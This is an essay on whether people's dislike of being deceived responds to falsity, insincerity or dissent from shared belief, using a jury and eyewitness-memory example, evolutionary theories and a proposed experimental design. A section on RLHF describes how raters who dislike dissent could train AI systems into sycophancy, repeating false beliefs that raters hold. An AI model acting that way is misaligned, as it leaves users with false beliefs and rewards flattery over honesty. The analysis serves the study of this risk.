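# Whether human aversion to being deceived tracks truth or shared social belief

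## The question and why the answer matters for training AI

People resent being deceived, avoid or punish those who deceive them, and tell pollsters that they value honesty highly. It is less clear whether they are reacting to statements that are false or to statements that depart from what the people around them believe. In everyday life these are usually the same statements, because much of what a group believes about everyday life is true. The question belongs to psychology and the philosophy of lying, but it now also matters in practice because AI developers train their systems on human judgments, including judgments of honesty.

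### A false statement that most people believe

In *What People Believe about How Memory Works*, Simons and Chabris (2011) found that 63% of a representative telephone sample of the US population agreed that memory works like a video camera. The expert consensus is that it doesn't. In a trial that rests on one eyewitness, one juror might say that memory works like a video camera, so the witness must be right. Another might say that it doesn't, and that a witness can be certain and mistaken. Which juror would make the rest of the jury angry?

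The example has to be both plainly false and widely believed, which makes better-known errors less suitable. Macdonald, Germine and colleagues (2017), in *Dispelling the Myth*, found that 93% of the public in their self-selected online sample believed that people learn better when teaching matches their "learning style". But Pesantez Aviles, Torres-Toukoumidis and colleagues (2026), in *Educational neuromyths in higher education*, point to a meta-analysis that found a small pooled advantage for such matching, so a teacher who repeats the claim is exaggerating more than stating a plain falsehood. The claim that we use only 10% of our brains is plainly false, but only 36% of the public in Macdonald's sample believed it.

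### Errors, lies and deceptions

The first juror's statement is false, though the juror believes every word. *Falsity* here means a mismatch between a statement and the world, and *insincerity* means a mismatch between a statement and what the speaker believes.

The traditional definition of lying, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), is that a person lies when she tells someone else something she believes to be false and intends that person to believe it. The statement itself can be true. In the encyclopedia's example, from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the man is somewhere else. The comrade is there, and the guards arrest him, but the prisoner has still lied. Philosophers dispute much of this definition, including whether a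 liar must intend to deceive, but Carson argues in *Lying, deception, and related concepts* that every reasonable definition requires the speaker to be insincere.

*Deception* means causing someone to hold a false belief on purpose, by false words, misleading true words or other means. A lie that nobody believes is therefore not deception. The term also covers keeping someone in a false belief they would otherwise have given up, which may be all a deceiver needs to do where most people are already wrong.

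*Shared belief*, or consensus, is what most members of the listener's group believe and expect one another to believe. Simons and Chabris measured only what people believe, not what they expect others to believe, and a person can hold the majority view without knowing that most people share it. *Dissent* is a statement's departure from shared belief, whether the statement is true or false. If most of the jury believes that memory works like a video camera, five speakers would be classified as follows.

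| Speaker | False? | Insincere? | Dissents? | Deceives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A juror who repeats the video-camera claim and believes it | Yes | No | No | No |
| A juror who denies it and believes her denial | No | No | Yes | No |
| A juror who knows the research and repeats the claim to get a conviction | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if it keeps the others in their error |
| A juror who believes the claim but denies it to get a friend acquitted | No | Yes | Yes | Not about memory: the belief he spreads is true |
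| A lawyer who says, truly, that the witness has told the same story four times, so that jurors will go on thinking of her memory as a recording | No | No | No | Yes, if it works |

### What it means to track truth

The jurors could easily get angry at the sincere dissenter, who has her facts right, without caring more about agreement than about truth. Like everyone, they know how memory works only through evidence, such as their own past mistakes, a study that an expert witness describes, or what other people say. Other people's opinions are weak evidence, but a juror who cared only about accuracy, and who had heard nothing on the subject except her neighbours' opinion, would still believe that memory works like a video camera and think the dissenter was misleading the jury.

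"Tracks truth" therefore needs a narrower meaning. A response tracks truth when it changes with evidence about the world even if what other people say stays the same. Suppose a juror watches a film of an event and sees that the confident accounts of people who were there are inaccurate, while the other jurors, as far as she knows, still believe what they did before. If her anger moves from the dissenter to the juror who repeats the claim, it tracks truth.

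The rival hypothesis is that the response changes with what the group believes even when the evidence about the world stays the same. If the juror learns nothing new about memory, only that the others have changed their minds, and her anger changes too, then it follows shared belief. One person's response may well follow both evidence and shared belief, to different degrees, so what matters is which prevails when they conflict. How the dislike of being deceived arose is a separate question, because it could have evolved as a protection against falsehood and still be triggered by dissent.

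Evidence is hard to separate from opinion because people's beliefs affect what they take the evidence to be. For example, many parents believe that sugar makes children hyperactive. According to *Complementary and Alternative Therapies for Pediatric Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder*, mothers who believed this were more likely to rate their child as disruptive when told that the child had eaten sugar than when told that it was a placebo. An experimenter studying how people use evidence therefore has to supply the evidence rather than rely on people's reports of what they saw.

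Some recent experiments seem at first to show that the aversion tracks truth. Molnar and Loewenstein ran four studies with 2,027 US adults, published as *The misery of misbelief* (2026) and described in *The difference between ‘agree to disagree’ and ‘you’re wrong’* (2026). In one study, participants who recalled a disagreement in which the other person was incorrect reported more distress and frustration than those who recalled one in which the other person merely saw things differently. In another, everyone read the same facts, for instance about a neighbour who believes that a politician is corrupt, and the experimenters changed only whether they called the neighbour's belief "different" or "incorrect". Calling it "incorrect" made participants substantially more disturbed.

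But in these studies, "incorrect" means only that the participant thought a view was wrong or the experimenters said it was. Nobody received any evidence about the politician. A juror who believes in the video camera would be completely confident that the accurate dissenter was incorrect, and would feel just as disturbed. The studies do count against the idea that people simply dislike any difference of opinion, but they don't show where the conviction that somebody is wrong comes from, and it may come from the group.

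### A third possibility

The anger may depend mostly on whether speakers mean what they say and whether they mean harm, and little on memory or the majority. If so, the two sincere jurors should anger no one, while the two insincere ones should cause plenty of anger once the others find them out, whichever side they take. The lawyer would be a harder case because she means every word but has a bad purpose.

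In *When liars are considered honest*, Lewandowsky, Garcia and colleagues offer some support for this. They distinguish the truth of an assertion, which depends on whether it matches the world, from the honesty of a person. They argue that people judge honesty by whether a speaker tries to convey how things are ("fact-speaking") or by whether he sincerely says what he believes ("belief-speaking"). People in liberal democracies say they value honesty in politicians above getting things done. Yet 75% of Republicans in an April 2018 poll called President Trump honest, and fact-checkers counted more than 30,000 false or misleading claims over his presidency. Lewandowsky and his co-authors suggest that his supporters were responding to apparent sincerity. They may be right, but we can't tell from the poll, because his supporters also shared many of his beliefs. If people's aversion to deception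 tracked shared belief, the poll result would be the same. The paper leaves to future research whether a preference for belief-speaking explains the acceptance of falsehoods.

Listeners also confuse sincerity with truth. Simons and Chabris complain that the media confuse innocent distortions of memory with intentional deceit. Anyone who believes that memory works like a video camera has a reason to make that mistake, because if the recording is intact, a wrong account of it must be a lie. Conversely, *The intentions of information sources can affect what information people think qualifies as true* describes how a source's apparent intentions can affect whether people count a claim as true, even when they already know the facts. Asking people whether a statement was false is therefore not a reliable way to find out whether falsity is what bothered them.

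### Three things called aversion

So far "anger" has covered three reactions that are better kept separate. The first is a feeling, such as distress or resentment. The second is a readiness to punish or avoid the speaker. The third is a stated preference, meaning what a person says she wants or approves of, as opposed to what she chooses when she has to give something up for it. These reactions can have different triggers, and a finding about one does not carry over to the others.

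In Molnar and Loewenstein's study of social media posts, participants read a hypothetical post that opposed their own view on a subject such as climate change or policing. The more confident they were that its author was wrong, the more disturbed they felt and the more likely they said they were to avoid, distrust or block that person. Confidence that the author merely thought differently did not predict avoidance, but it did make them less able to imagine the author as a relative or partner. Setionago (2026), in *People are far more disturbed by someone who is “wrong”*, notes that the emotions in these studies were self-reported and the situations recalled or hypothetical. What people say they would do, such as block someone, may therefore differ from what they do.

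Work on younger participants suggests a similar split. In *The role of theory of mind, group norms and intentionality*, a study of how children and adolescents judge someone who spreads misinformation, participants who were better at working out what others think judged the misinformer more harshly and were more willing to recommend punishment. The paper suggests that the other participants may have weighed different considerations when deciding whether to include the misinformer in their group, which was a separate decision from condemning that person.

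### Why this matters for training AI

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe three stages in *Position*, a paper that doubts whether such judgments are always genuine preferences. First, people called *raters* compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the *reward model*, then learns to predict those choices. Finally, developers adjust the system so that the reward model scores its answers as highly as possible. Honesty is often one of the raters' criteria, but Ghafouri and colleagues point out that raters can interpret such abstract criteria differently. For example, one rater may take honesty to mean accuracy, while another takes it to mean sincerity.

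A rating is closest to a stated preference. Raters sacrifice nothing by giving one and have nobody to avoid or punish, although irritation may well affect their scores. The reward model learns from the raters' choices and has no separate access to the facts. If raters dislike answers that conflict with the evidence they have, training will reward answers that fit that evidence. If they dislike dissent, training will reward agreement, and the system will drift towards *sycophancy*, the tendency to say what its user or rater already believes or wants to hear. If they dislike apparent insincerity, training will reward a sincere manner.

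On most questions the first two of these coincide. Where shared belief is correct, a false answer also contradicts shared belief, and raters mark it down whichever of the two they dislike, so no number of such ratings would distinguish the hypotheses. The hypotheses predict different ratings only where shared belief is wrong. For example, if a system is asked whether a jury can rely on a confident eyewitness, a rater who believes memory works like a video camera has to choose between an answer that repeats the error and one that corrects it. A rater who tracks truth can be persuaded by good evidence for the correction, but a rater who follows shared belief will mark the correction down however good the evidence is.

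Better-informed raters would reduce the number of such cases but not eliminate them, because someone who is right about most of a subject can still be confidently wrong about part of it. Macdonald and colleagues found that the public accepted an average of 68% of seven common myths about the brain and learning, while people who had taken many university courses on the brain accepted 46%. Pesantez Aviles and colleagues surveyed a non-representative sample of 269 university teachers in Ecuador. On average, 91.9% agreed with each of four well-supported statements about learning, but the teachers also accepted about six of eleven myths. Those who knew more of the facts accepted slightly more of the myths, if anything.

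A dislike of dissent among raters would hardly matter while an AI system knows less than they do, because they can recognise most of its errors. Once the system knows more, that dislike would count against it on the answers where it is right and they are wrong, which are the ones that could teach them something. A juror who sincerely says that memory works like a video camera is only mistaken, but a system that has the correct account available and repeats the false one because raters prefer it is much closer to a juror who knows the research and keeps the others in error on purpose. Whether a system can have a purpose in this sense is open to argument, but the listener ends up with the same false belief, and training has rewarded the system for leaving it in place.

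## What each account of the aversion predicts

People could have come to dislike being deceived for several reasons, which imply different treatment of two of the jurors. The *true dissenter* rightly denies that memory works like a video camera, while the *false conformist* repeats the claim along with everyone else. Both are sincere. If the dislike exists to keep out false information, one would expect the false conformist to cause more annoyance, and if it exists to hold groups together, the true dissenter. The accounts' actual predictions are less clear-cut, mainly because nobody in a jury room can look up the truth about memory. Few of the accounts were written to address this question, so their predictions often have to be inferred.

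### Protection against false information

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, claim that humans have a set of mental mechanisms, called *epistemic vigilance*, that guard against misinformation from others. They argue that people depend heavily on what others tell them, and that trusting others' competence blindly would do little harm, because others are mistaken no more often than we are and know things we don't. The danger comes from speakers' interests, because a listener wants true, relevant information, while a speaker wants to produce some effect in the listener and does best to say whatever will produce it, true or false. Without a defence, listeners could lose more from communication than they gain.

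Hugo Mercier, who also co-wrote that paper, gives the evolutionary side of the argument in an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*. If animals did not benefit on average from receiving messages, they would evolve to stop receiving them, much as cave animals lose their sight. Communication can survive even between enemies if the message is reliable. For example, some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs approach, which shows the dogs that they are fit enough to escape. The dogs can rely on this signal because a sick gazelle can't produce it. Anyone can say something false, however, so human listeners need some other safeguard.

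Chimpanzees usually ignore a person who points to help them find something, because they live among others they have little reason to trust. Humans accept far more information than any other great ape, and Mercier thinks they can do so safely because they check it. He therefore rejects the idea that our ancestors started out gullible and slowly became more sceptical. Sperber and colleagues compare this checking to walking down a crowded street, where people don't worry much about collisions because everyone pays a little attention to everyone else.

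Listeners can check the source, by asking whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, or they can check the content against what they already believe. Comparing each new statement with everything one knows would take too long, so Sperber and colleagues suggest that listeners use only the few beliefs that come to mind anyway as they interpret it. When those beliefs conflict with the statement, the outcome depends on how much the listener trusts the speaker and how sure she is of her own view. She will dismiss a drunk who says there is a white elephant around the corner. If a man she took to be in his early twenties tells her he is 29, she will correct herself. If she trusts the speaker and is also sure of her own view, she has to revise one or the other, and it isn't obvious which.

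Although this check serves to keep out falsehood, in the jury room it initially works against the true dissenter. When a juror who is sure that memory is like a recording hears another juror with no special authority deny it, the easiest conclusion is that the other juror is wrong. She readily accepts the false conformist's statement because it fits what she already believes.

But the dissenter can argue, and Sperber and colleagues believe that reasoning exists largely for this situation, so that speakers can persuade listeners who won't just take their word, and listeners can judge whether the argument is good. Mercier reports that people who are confident of the wrong answer to a small logical or mathematical problem change their minds quite easily when someone shows them a good argument. In dozens of other experiments, good arguments and facts from a trusted authority moved people in the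 expected direction, though often not very far. Mercier mentions only two documented cases in which they moved people the wrong way. The protective account therefore predicts that people will at first suspect the dissenter, who is right, and then shift their suspicion to the conformist, who is wrong, as the evidence comes in.

Michaelian, in *The Evolution of Testimony* (2013), argues that Sperber and his co-authors overestimate how vigilant listeners are. If most speakers were honest most of the time, listeners would benefit from communication even if they caught only a few of the remaining lies. That people keep listening to one another therefore does not show whether listeners are vigilant or speakers are mostly honest. Sperber and colleagues had already argued that speakers are honest partly because listeners are vigilant, which makes lying worthwhile less often. Michaelian disagrees,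 and thinks that people monitor others for dishonesty only rarely and deliberately, when something has prompted them to.

Neither account explains much about resentment. A listener can reject a statement without disliking the person who made it, so the protective account needs a further step to explain why she gets angry. She may get angry because anger deters people from misleading her again. This would explain anger at the juror who knows the research and repeats the video-camera claim to get a conviction better than anger at the sincere false conformist, who didn't know that she was misleading anyone, although anger might make her more careful. So even an aversion that exists to protect people from falsehood could be stronger towards liars than towards people who are wrong.

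### Choosing partners

*The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* (Heintz, Karabegovic and Molnar, 2016) starts from the problem of finding good people to work with. A partner has to be competent but also leave you a decent share of the results. You may do better to hunt with a mediocre hunter who shares than with the best hunter in the community if he keeps most of the meat. The paper cites a study of the Martu, an Aboriginal people of Western Australia, who most often chose to hunt with those who shared the most rather than the most skilled.

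The results of someone's past actions are an unreliable guide to how they will behave in future. A selfish person may be generous for a while to exploit you later, and a helpful one may let you down through bad luck. Incentives also change, for example when two people are about to part for good. People can predict behavior better by working out what others intended, and Heintz and colleagues review evidence that they do this. In one set of hypothetical scenarios about finding food, participants thought better of people who put great effort into providing a little food than of people who provided a lot with almost no effort. By age four, children can tell a mistake from a deliberate deception.

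The children may be less perceptive than this suggests. In the experiments by Mascaro and Sperber that Heintz and his co-authors cite, the experimenters told the children in advance that a puppet was mean or a liar. As Michaelian points out, the results show that children can use what they know about a speaker's character, but not whether they can detect dishonesty for themselves.

Heintz and colleagues mainly try to explain why people are honest. They think honesty convinces others that one is worth cooperating with. They don't spell out the converse, but it follows naturally that a lie exposes a bad partner. On this account, a listener who believes that both the true dissenter and the false conformist are sincere has no reason to resent either of them. If she later learns the truth about memory, she may stop relying on the false conformist's opinions about it. She should resent the juror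 who knows the research and repeats the claim anyway, and also the juror who believes the claim but denies it to help a friend, even though what he says happens to be true. This account gives an evolutionary reason why people might react more to insincerity and bad intentions than to falsity or dissent.

Shared belief can still influence the reaction in two ways. First, people have to infer a speaker's intentions. A juror who finds it obvious that memory works like a recording may doubt that the dissenter means what she says, and may start to wonder whether she knows the defendant.

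The second is that Heintz and colleagues use "honesty" broadly, to mean a disposition to follow the moral rules and social norms of one's community. What others expect of a good partner depends partly on local tradition. They imagine a community where people think it honest to give a low-born hunting partner no more than a third of the game, and argue that a high-born hunter there would not improve his reputation by giving more. By the same reasoning, in a community that expects people not to contradict their elders, anyone who does so marks herself as an unreliable partner, even if she is right.

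### Holding a group together

Some beliefs may be useful to the people who hold them for reasons that have nothing to do with accuracy. Petersen, Osmundsen and Tooby (2020), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of Conflict and the Functions of Falsehood*, point out that humans usually fight in groups, and that a group which coordinates well has an advantage over one that doesn't. They suggest that false claims can help a group in three ways:

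- A lurid rumour about the enemy gets everyone's attention and tells them that it is time to act. The truth is seldom gruesome enough to do this as well.
- A strange belief shows loyalty, because hardly anyone would come to hold it without belonging to the group. Anyone can believe an evident truth.
- A prospective leader who flatly contradicts what others believe shows that he is willing to challenge them.

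According to Petersen and colleagues, people in these situations choose what to repeat for its effect on the group, regardless of whether it is true. They don't think the human mind seeks out falsehoods. They also think that people suspend their epistemic vigilance towards claims that suit their own side, especially during a conflict.

The philosopher Dan Williams calls beliefs adopted for social rewards *socially adaptive*. Cardiff University's *The Social Roots of Irrationality* (2022) describes two kinds: beliefs that we benefit from spreading, such as flattering ones about ourselves or our group, and beliefs that display our qualities and loyalties. According to the essay, group members reward people who justify the group's preferred beliefs and shun people who challenge them. Alexander (2025), in *What future for truth?*, adds that someone may keep a belief even after others have shown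 it to be false, if she would lose too much by giving it up.

If this account is right, group members will resent a dissenter who is right as disloyal and welcome a conformist who repeats a falsehood. Evidence for the dissenter's view should make little difference, and might even make things worse for him. If a belief shows loyalty because the facts don't support it, stronger evidence against it makes the conformist look more loyal. The conformist may not have to believe what he says, because repeating something that outsiders condemn makes it harder for him to join them.

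The account applies only to beliefs that mark a group, and above all to groups in conflict. Most jurors' beliefs about how memory works don't mark them as members of any group, so the account predicts very little about an ordinary jury. It would predict more if the jury split into factions and repeating the video-camera claim became a mark of the faction in favour of conviction. Petersen and colleagues present their proposals as hypotheses and don't claim to have firm evidence for them. They also cite a finding that people lose reputation when they share false information, so falsehoods have a drawback even where they are useful.

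This account does not wholly conflict with the protective one. Sperber and colleagues accept that people often go along with their community's views to fit in, without being strongly committed to their truth, and that the content of some ideas matters less than who shares them. One person may therefore question a used-car dealer closely and never question her party's slogans. The two accounts differ over how common each kind of case is.

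### Seeing the world as others do

Dissent can be unpleasant even when there is no enemy and no loyalty to prove. In *Shared Reality*, Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine (2009) propose that people want to experience the world as others do, partly to feel close to them and partly to feel sure of their own views. An impression feels doubtful until someone else shares it, and then it starts to feel like a fact.

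The main evidence comes from experiments in which participants describe an ambiguous person to someone who likes or dislikes him. They slant the description to suit their audience, and later remember the person in the same slanted way. Echterhoff, Higgins and their colleagues found that this effect weakened or disappeared when the audience belonged to another group, or when participants slanted the description for some other reason, such as money. The effect therefore seems to depend on wanting to share the audience's view, because slanting the description is not enough to produce it.

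On this theory, the true dissenter should disturb a listener most when she is unsure of her own view and thinks the dissenter's opinion counts. She can dismiss an outsider's dissent. The false conformist reassures her. Evidence about memory would ease her discomfort only if it made her sure enough to do without other people's agreement. The theory also implies that she should resent a juror who turns out to have been pretending to agree with her, because she wanted someone else to share her view and nobody did.

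Echterhoff and Higgins were explaining how people come to share a view, and extending their theory to a dislike of deception is an inference. The experiments by Molnar and Loewenstein fit the theory only in part. If people only wanted to share a view, a mere difference in views should have disturbed participants as much as an error did, but it didn't. The theory does explain why a mere difference made it harder for participants to imagine the other person as a relative or partner.

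### Nietzsche and Bernard Williams

In his 1873 essay *On Truth and Lies in a Nonmoral Sense*, Friedrich Nietzsche denies that people object to deception as such. He imagines them agreeing to live together in peace and settling on names for things. A liar misuses these names, for example by calling himself rich when the right word is "poor". If he does this selfishly and harms others, they stop trusting him and shut him out. Nietzsche argues that they hate the harm, and that they likewise want truth only for its pleasant consequences. They don't care about knowledge without consequences, and they are hostile to truths that might hurt them.

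Nietzsche says that words are metaphors people have used for so long that they no longer notice they are metaphors. In his view, being truthful only means using the customary metaphors, so it is a duty to lie in the way everybody else does.

If people hate only harm, their reaction will depend on who stands to lose. The false conformist will anger the defendant's family if her mistake helps convict him, but hardly anyone if the case is trivial. The true dissenter will anger jurors who once convicted someone on one eyewitness's word and would rather not think about it. If people hate a break with custom, the dissenter offends them simply by dissenting, and they consider the conformist truthful.

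However, the claim about custom is weaker than it looks. A poor man who says he is rich misuses the word "rich" even if the whole town believes him. If he admits that he is poor, he contradicts the town but uses the word correctly. People who speak the same language have to agree on what words mean, but they can disagree about what the words apply to. To get from shared words to shared beliefs, Nietzsche needs his larger claim that there is nothing behind the customary metaphors that a statement could match. If that were so, no one who disagreed with the shared belief could be right.

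In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Bernard Williams also imagines a simple early society, but he draws a different conclusion. People in different places see different things, and they all benefit from pooling what they know. For this they need two virtues. *Accuracy* is taking the trouble to get one's beliefs right, and *Sincerity* is saying what one believes. Someone can have either virtue without the other, as a careful liar and an honest but sloppy person do.

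By this standard, the false conformist is sincere, so she isn't a liar, but she may be at fault for never having looked into the matter. The true dissenter has both virtues, and such a society needs people like her most because she knows something that the others don't. They might not thank her for it, though. Bernard Williams is describing what people need from one another, which doesn't imply that they recognise it when they get it.

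He also argues against the idea that people care only about consequences. If everyone valued truthfulness only for its benefits, everyone would expect others to lie whenever lying benefited them more, and trust would collapse. People get those benefits only if they also value truthfulness for its own sake. Heintz and colleagues make a similar point about evolution. Someone who is honest only by calculation will sometimes miscalculate, for instance by cheating when she wrongly thinks that nobody is watching. Potential partners are also fairly good at telling calculated generosity from genuine generosity, so the best way to seem like a good partner is to be one. Even if Nietzsche is right about why people came to dislike deception, he could be wrong about what they dislike now.

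### Function and cue

The *function* of a disposition is what evolution or learning produced it to do. Its *cue* is the sign that sets it off. Petersen and colleagues give the example of rival male deer, which size each other up before they fight. The function is to avoid fights they would lose. At a distance, the cue is the loudness of the other deer's roar. Loudness reflects body size only roughly, so the deer sometimes have to come closer and walk side by side to get a better look. Animals of many species raise their hair to look bigger, and a rival may retreat because of the hair even though the function of the assessment is to measure muscle.

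An aversion to falsehood also needs a cue, since listeners can seldom check a statement when they hear it. They are poor at recognising liars. Michaelian cites a review in which people distinguished lies from truths about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of 46 studies on whether liars look away more than truth-tellers do, five found that they do, six found the opposite, and 35 found no relationship. Yet in a survey across 75 countries, 64% of people said that liars look away.

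Most such experiments ask people to judge recorded statements by strangers, and some researchers have argued that people do better with those they know. According to Michaelian, studies of couples and other close relationships don't support this. But this result concerns how well listeners judge a speaker's behaviour, and they may be better at judging what the speaker says.

To judge what the speaker says, the listener has to compare it with her existing beliefs, which come largely from the same kinds of people as everyone else's. The dissenter will therefore seem wrong to her even if she has never thought about what the other jurors believe.

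If she does think about it, their opinion gives her a further reason for suspicion. Suppose that a listener with no opinion on a yes/no question asks four people, each of whom is right 70% of the time and has reached an answer independently. Three say yes and one says no. If the answer is yes, the probability of getting those four replies is 0.7³ × 0.3. If the answer is no, it is 0.3³ × 0.7. Dividing the first by the second gives

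(0.7 / 0.3)² ≈ 5.4,

so the odds are about 5.4 to 1 in favour of the majority, which is a probability of 84%. In effect, the dissenter cancels out one of the three, and the listener is left with two people who agree. If she cares about nothing but the truth, she should side with the majority, and she will treat an accurate dissenter as mistaken about one time in six.

This depends on the four having made up their minds separately. If the three only repeated a single source that is also right 70% of the time, they count as one informant and the odds are even. Sperber and colleagues likewise argue that a widely shared idea deserves extra credence only if people came to it independently, which they often haven't. Some ideas spread only because they are already widespread. Sperber and colleagues suggest that people may notice this lack of independence when it is obvious in a face-to-face conversation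 but miss it in a whole population. They also mention a rival proposal, by Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, that humans have an evolved bias towards adopting whatever most of their community does and thinks.

The calculation also depends on informants being right more often than not. At most 37% of people in Simons and Chabris's survey rejected the video-camera claim. If four independent informants are each right only 37% of the time, a three-to-one majority has about a 26% chance of being right, and the listener should believe the dissenter. But to know this, she would already have to know that most people are wrong about memory, in which case she wouldn't need to ask them.

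People could therefore be hostile to a dissenter who is right even if the aversion exists to protect them from falsehood. Researchers can test whether a listener is using the majority as evidence by changing the strength of the evidence on each side without changing how many people agree. For example, they might tell the listener that the three people in the majority copied one source, or that the dissenter is a memory researcher who is right 95% of the time. That dissenter would outweigh three independent informants who are each right 70% of the time, by about 1.5 to 1. In either case, a listener who wants the truth should become less hostile to the dissenter, while one who is defending a group's belief has no reason to.

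If a person still resents a claim that contradicts shared belief after learning that it is true, her aversion tracks shared belief. This doesn't show what the aversion evolved to do, because a cue can keep working after it becomes misleading. Raised fur, for example, can deter a rival by making an animal look larger than it is. For training AI, the cue is what matters, because raters' choices don't show what their dislike evolved to do.

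An aversion whose function is social, such as avoiding bad partners, could still track truth fairly well. Listeners can't see a speaker's intentions, and one of the few signs available to them is that a statement has turned out to be false. They may then blame a speaker for an honest mistake, such as sincerely repeating a false belief her group shares, as if she had lied.

For a listener who starts out believing that memory works like a video camera, the predictions are as follows.

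| Account | Sincere true dissenter | Sincere false conformist | After good evidence for the dissenter's claim | If a speaker turns out to be insincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against false information | Suspicion, because she contradicts the listener and the majority | Acceptance | Suspicion moves to the conformist, unless the cue is rigid | Distrust, whichever side the speaker took |
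| Choosing partners | Little resentment, if the listener believes that she means it | Little resentment | Less reliance on the conformist's opinions, but no anger | Strong resentment, whichever side the speaker took |
| Holding a group together | Resentment, where the belief marks the group | Welcome | Little change, or more credit to the conformist for loyalty | Little resentment of a conformist whose words still commit him to the group |
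| Shared reality | Discomfort, most of all if the listener is unsure and values her opinion | Reassurance | Less discomfort, if the listener becomes sure of the facts | Resentment of someone who pretended to agree |
| Nietzsche | Resentment, if the truth hurts or because she breaks with custom | Acceptance, unless the error does harm | Depends on whether the truth is welcome | Resentment only if the lie does harm |
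| Bernard Williams (what listeners ought to feel) | Respect, once they can see that she is right | Blame for carelessness, if she could have checked | More respect for the dissenter | Blame for lying, even if the statement was true |

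## How to design a test that separates the hypotheses

Suppose a researcher asks people to rate how angry various statements made them, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Suppose also that true statements that everyone around them already believed score 1 on average, and false statements that nobody else believed score 5. She can't tell from the 4-point gap why people got angry. Falsity could account for all 4 points, others' disbelief could account for all 4, or each could account for 2.

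Most everyday statements are of these two kinds, and insincere statements are often false. In *Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?*, Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger (2024) suppose that people may lie more often by saying false things than true ones, though they expect the link between lying and falsity to be far from perfect. A builder who tells a customer that her leaking roof is sound says something false, knows that it is false, and contradicts the neighbours, who can see the leak. Almost any account of what people dislike about deception would explain her anger at him.

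### The eight combinations

The simplest way to get the rarer combinations is to keep the speaker's words the same and change the circumstances. For example, a jury has to decide whether a street lamp was on during a robbery, and one juror says, "The lamp was out." The experimenter can vary whether the lamp was out, what the other jurors believe, and what the speaker believes. The video-camera claim about memory is unsuitable because it is false whatever the experimenter does.

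| The lamp was | Other jurors believe it was | The speaker believes it was | So the statement is | Anger (imaginary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out | Out | Out | True, agreeing, sincere | 1 |
| On | Out | Out | False, agreeing, sincere | 2 |
| Out | On | Out | True, dissenting, sincere | 4 |
| On | On | Out | False, dissenting, sincere | 5 |
| Out | Out | On | True, agreeing, insincere | 3 |
| On | Out | On | False, agreeing, insincere | 4 |
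| Out | On | On | True, dissenting, insincere | 6 |
| On | On | On | False, dissenting, insincere | 7 |

The researcher can now divide her gap of 4. Among sincere speakers, making an agreeing statement false raises anger from 1 to 2, and making a true statement dissent raises it from 1 to 4. Falsity therefore accounts for 1 point and dissent for 3. These imaginary people dislike being misinformed, but they dislike being contradicted three times as much. The whole table fits the formula

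anger = 1 + (1 × F) + (3 × D) + (2 × I),

where F is 1 if the statement is false and 0 if it is true, D is 1 if it dissents, and I is 1 if it is insincere. An ordinary lie, like the builder's, scores 1 + 1 + 3 + 2 = 7.

The formula is additive, which means that falsity adds the same amount whether or not the speaker dissents. Real ratings may not behave like this. If the effect of falsity depends on dissent, the two *interact*, and the size of the interaction is

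(false, dissenting) − (false, agreeing) − (true, dissenting) + (true, agreeing).

For the sincere speakers above, the interaction is 5 − 2 − 4 + 1 = 0. If the false dissenter had scored 7 instead of 5, it would be 2, and falsity would add 1 point for speakers who agree with the group but 3 for those who don't. People would then be more lenient towards errors they share. If the false dissenter had scored 4, the interaction would be −1, and whether a dissenter was right would make no difference to her score. In either case, no single number would describe how much people mind falsity. But some interactions come only from the limits of the scale. A participant who has already given 6 out of 7 can't add 3 more, so a researcher whose ratings bunch near 7 should use a longer scale or milder cases.

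Another useful condition would give participants no information about the speaker's sincerity. If falsity makes them angry in that condition but has no effect when they know the speaker believed what she said, they were treating falsity as a sign of insincerity.

An experimenter who varies a speaker's sincerity can easily vary the speaker's intentions by accident. A juror who says the lamp was out, while believing that it was on, presumably has a reason. If every insincere juror is trying to free a guilty friend, the 2 points attributed to insincerity may be due to that motive instead. Separating the two requires adding intention as a fourth factor, which makes sixteen combinations, or at least including a few insincere speakers who mean well.

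### Changing one thing at a time

It is hard to change what the group believes without also changing what the participant takes to be true. In *Social Prevalence Is Rationally Integrated in Belief Updating*, participants estimated how likely fringe claims were to be true, such as that the earth is flat, and how many people in 100 believed them. They then saw how many of ten survey respondents believed each claim, and answered again. They took other people's beliefs into account when revising their own. In the jury experiment, participants who hear that the others think the lamp was on may likewise conclude that it was on. Some of the 3 points attributed to dissent would then be due to perceived falsity.

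Telling participants that the majority copied one source may not help separate the hypotheses. *The Illusion of Consensus* reports four experiments in which people were as confident in a conclusion when the agreement came from a single source as when it came from independent ones. Someone who cares only about the truth may overlook the copying and stay hostile to the dissenter, so continued hostility doesn't prove that a participant is defending the group.

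The better remedy is to give participants strong evidence about the lamp, then ask them how likely it is that the lamp was out. If their answers still vary with the other jurors' opinion, the measured effect of dissent partly reflects their beliefs about the lamp. Without that evidence, whether the claim was false also could not affect their anger, however much they cared about the truth.

An experimenter can tell participants whether a claim is true, as the narrator of a story does, but they may not believe it, particularly when the person making the claim belongs to their own party. In *Who Sees Which Political Falsehoods as More Acceptable and Why*, Galak and Critcher avoided an all-knowing narrator, reasoning that voters rarely know for certain what is true or what a politician believes. Their participants read a realistic newspaper page reporting that a politician's claim was false,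 then rated from −3 to +3 how likely the claim was to be true, how likely he was to believe it, and how justifiable it was to make it. Galak and Critcher could therefore compare judgments of justifiability while holding the first two ratings constant.

Across their first four studies, with 1,839 participants, a one-standard-deviation increase in the belief that the claim was true went with a rise of 0.83 points in justifiability. The same increase in the belief that the politician was sincere went with a rise of 0.36 points. Nobody assigned these beliefs at random, so the difference doesn't show that falsity matters more than insincerity. A participant who has already decided to excuse a politician may say that his claim is true to justify that decision.

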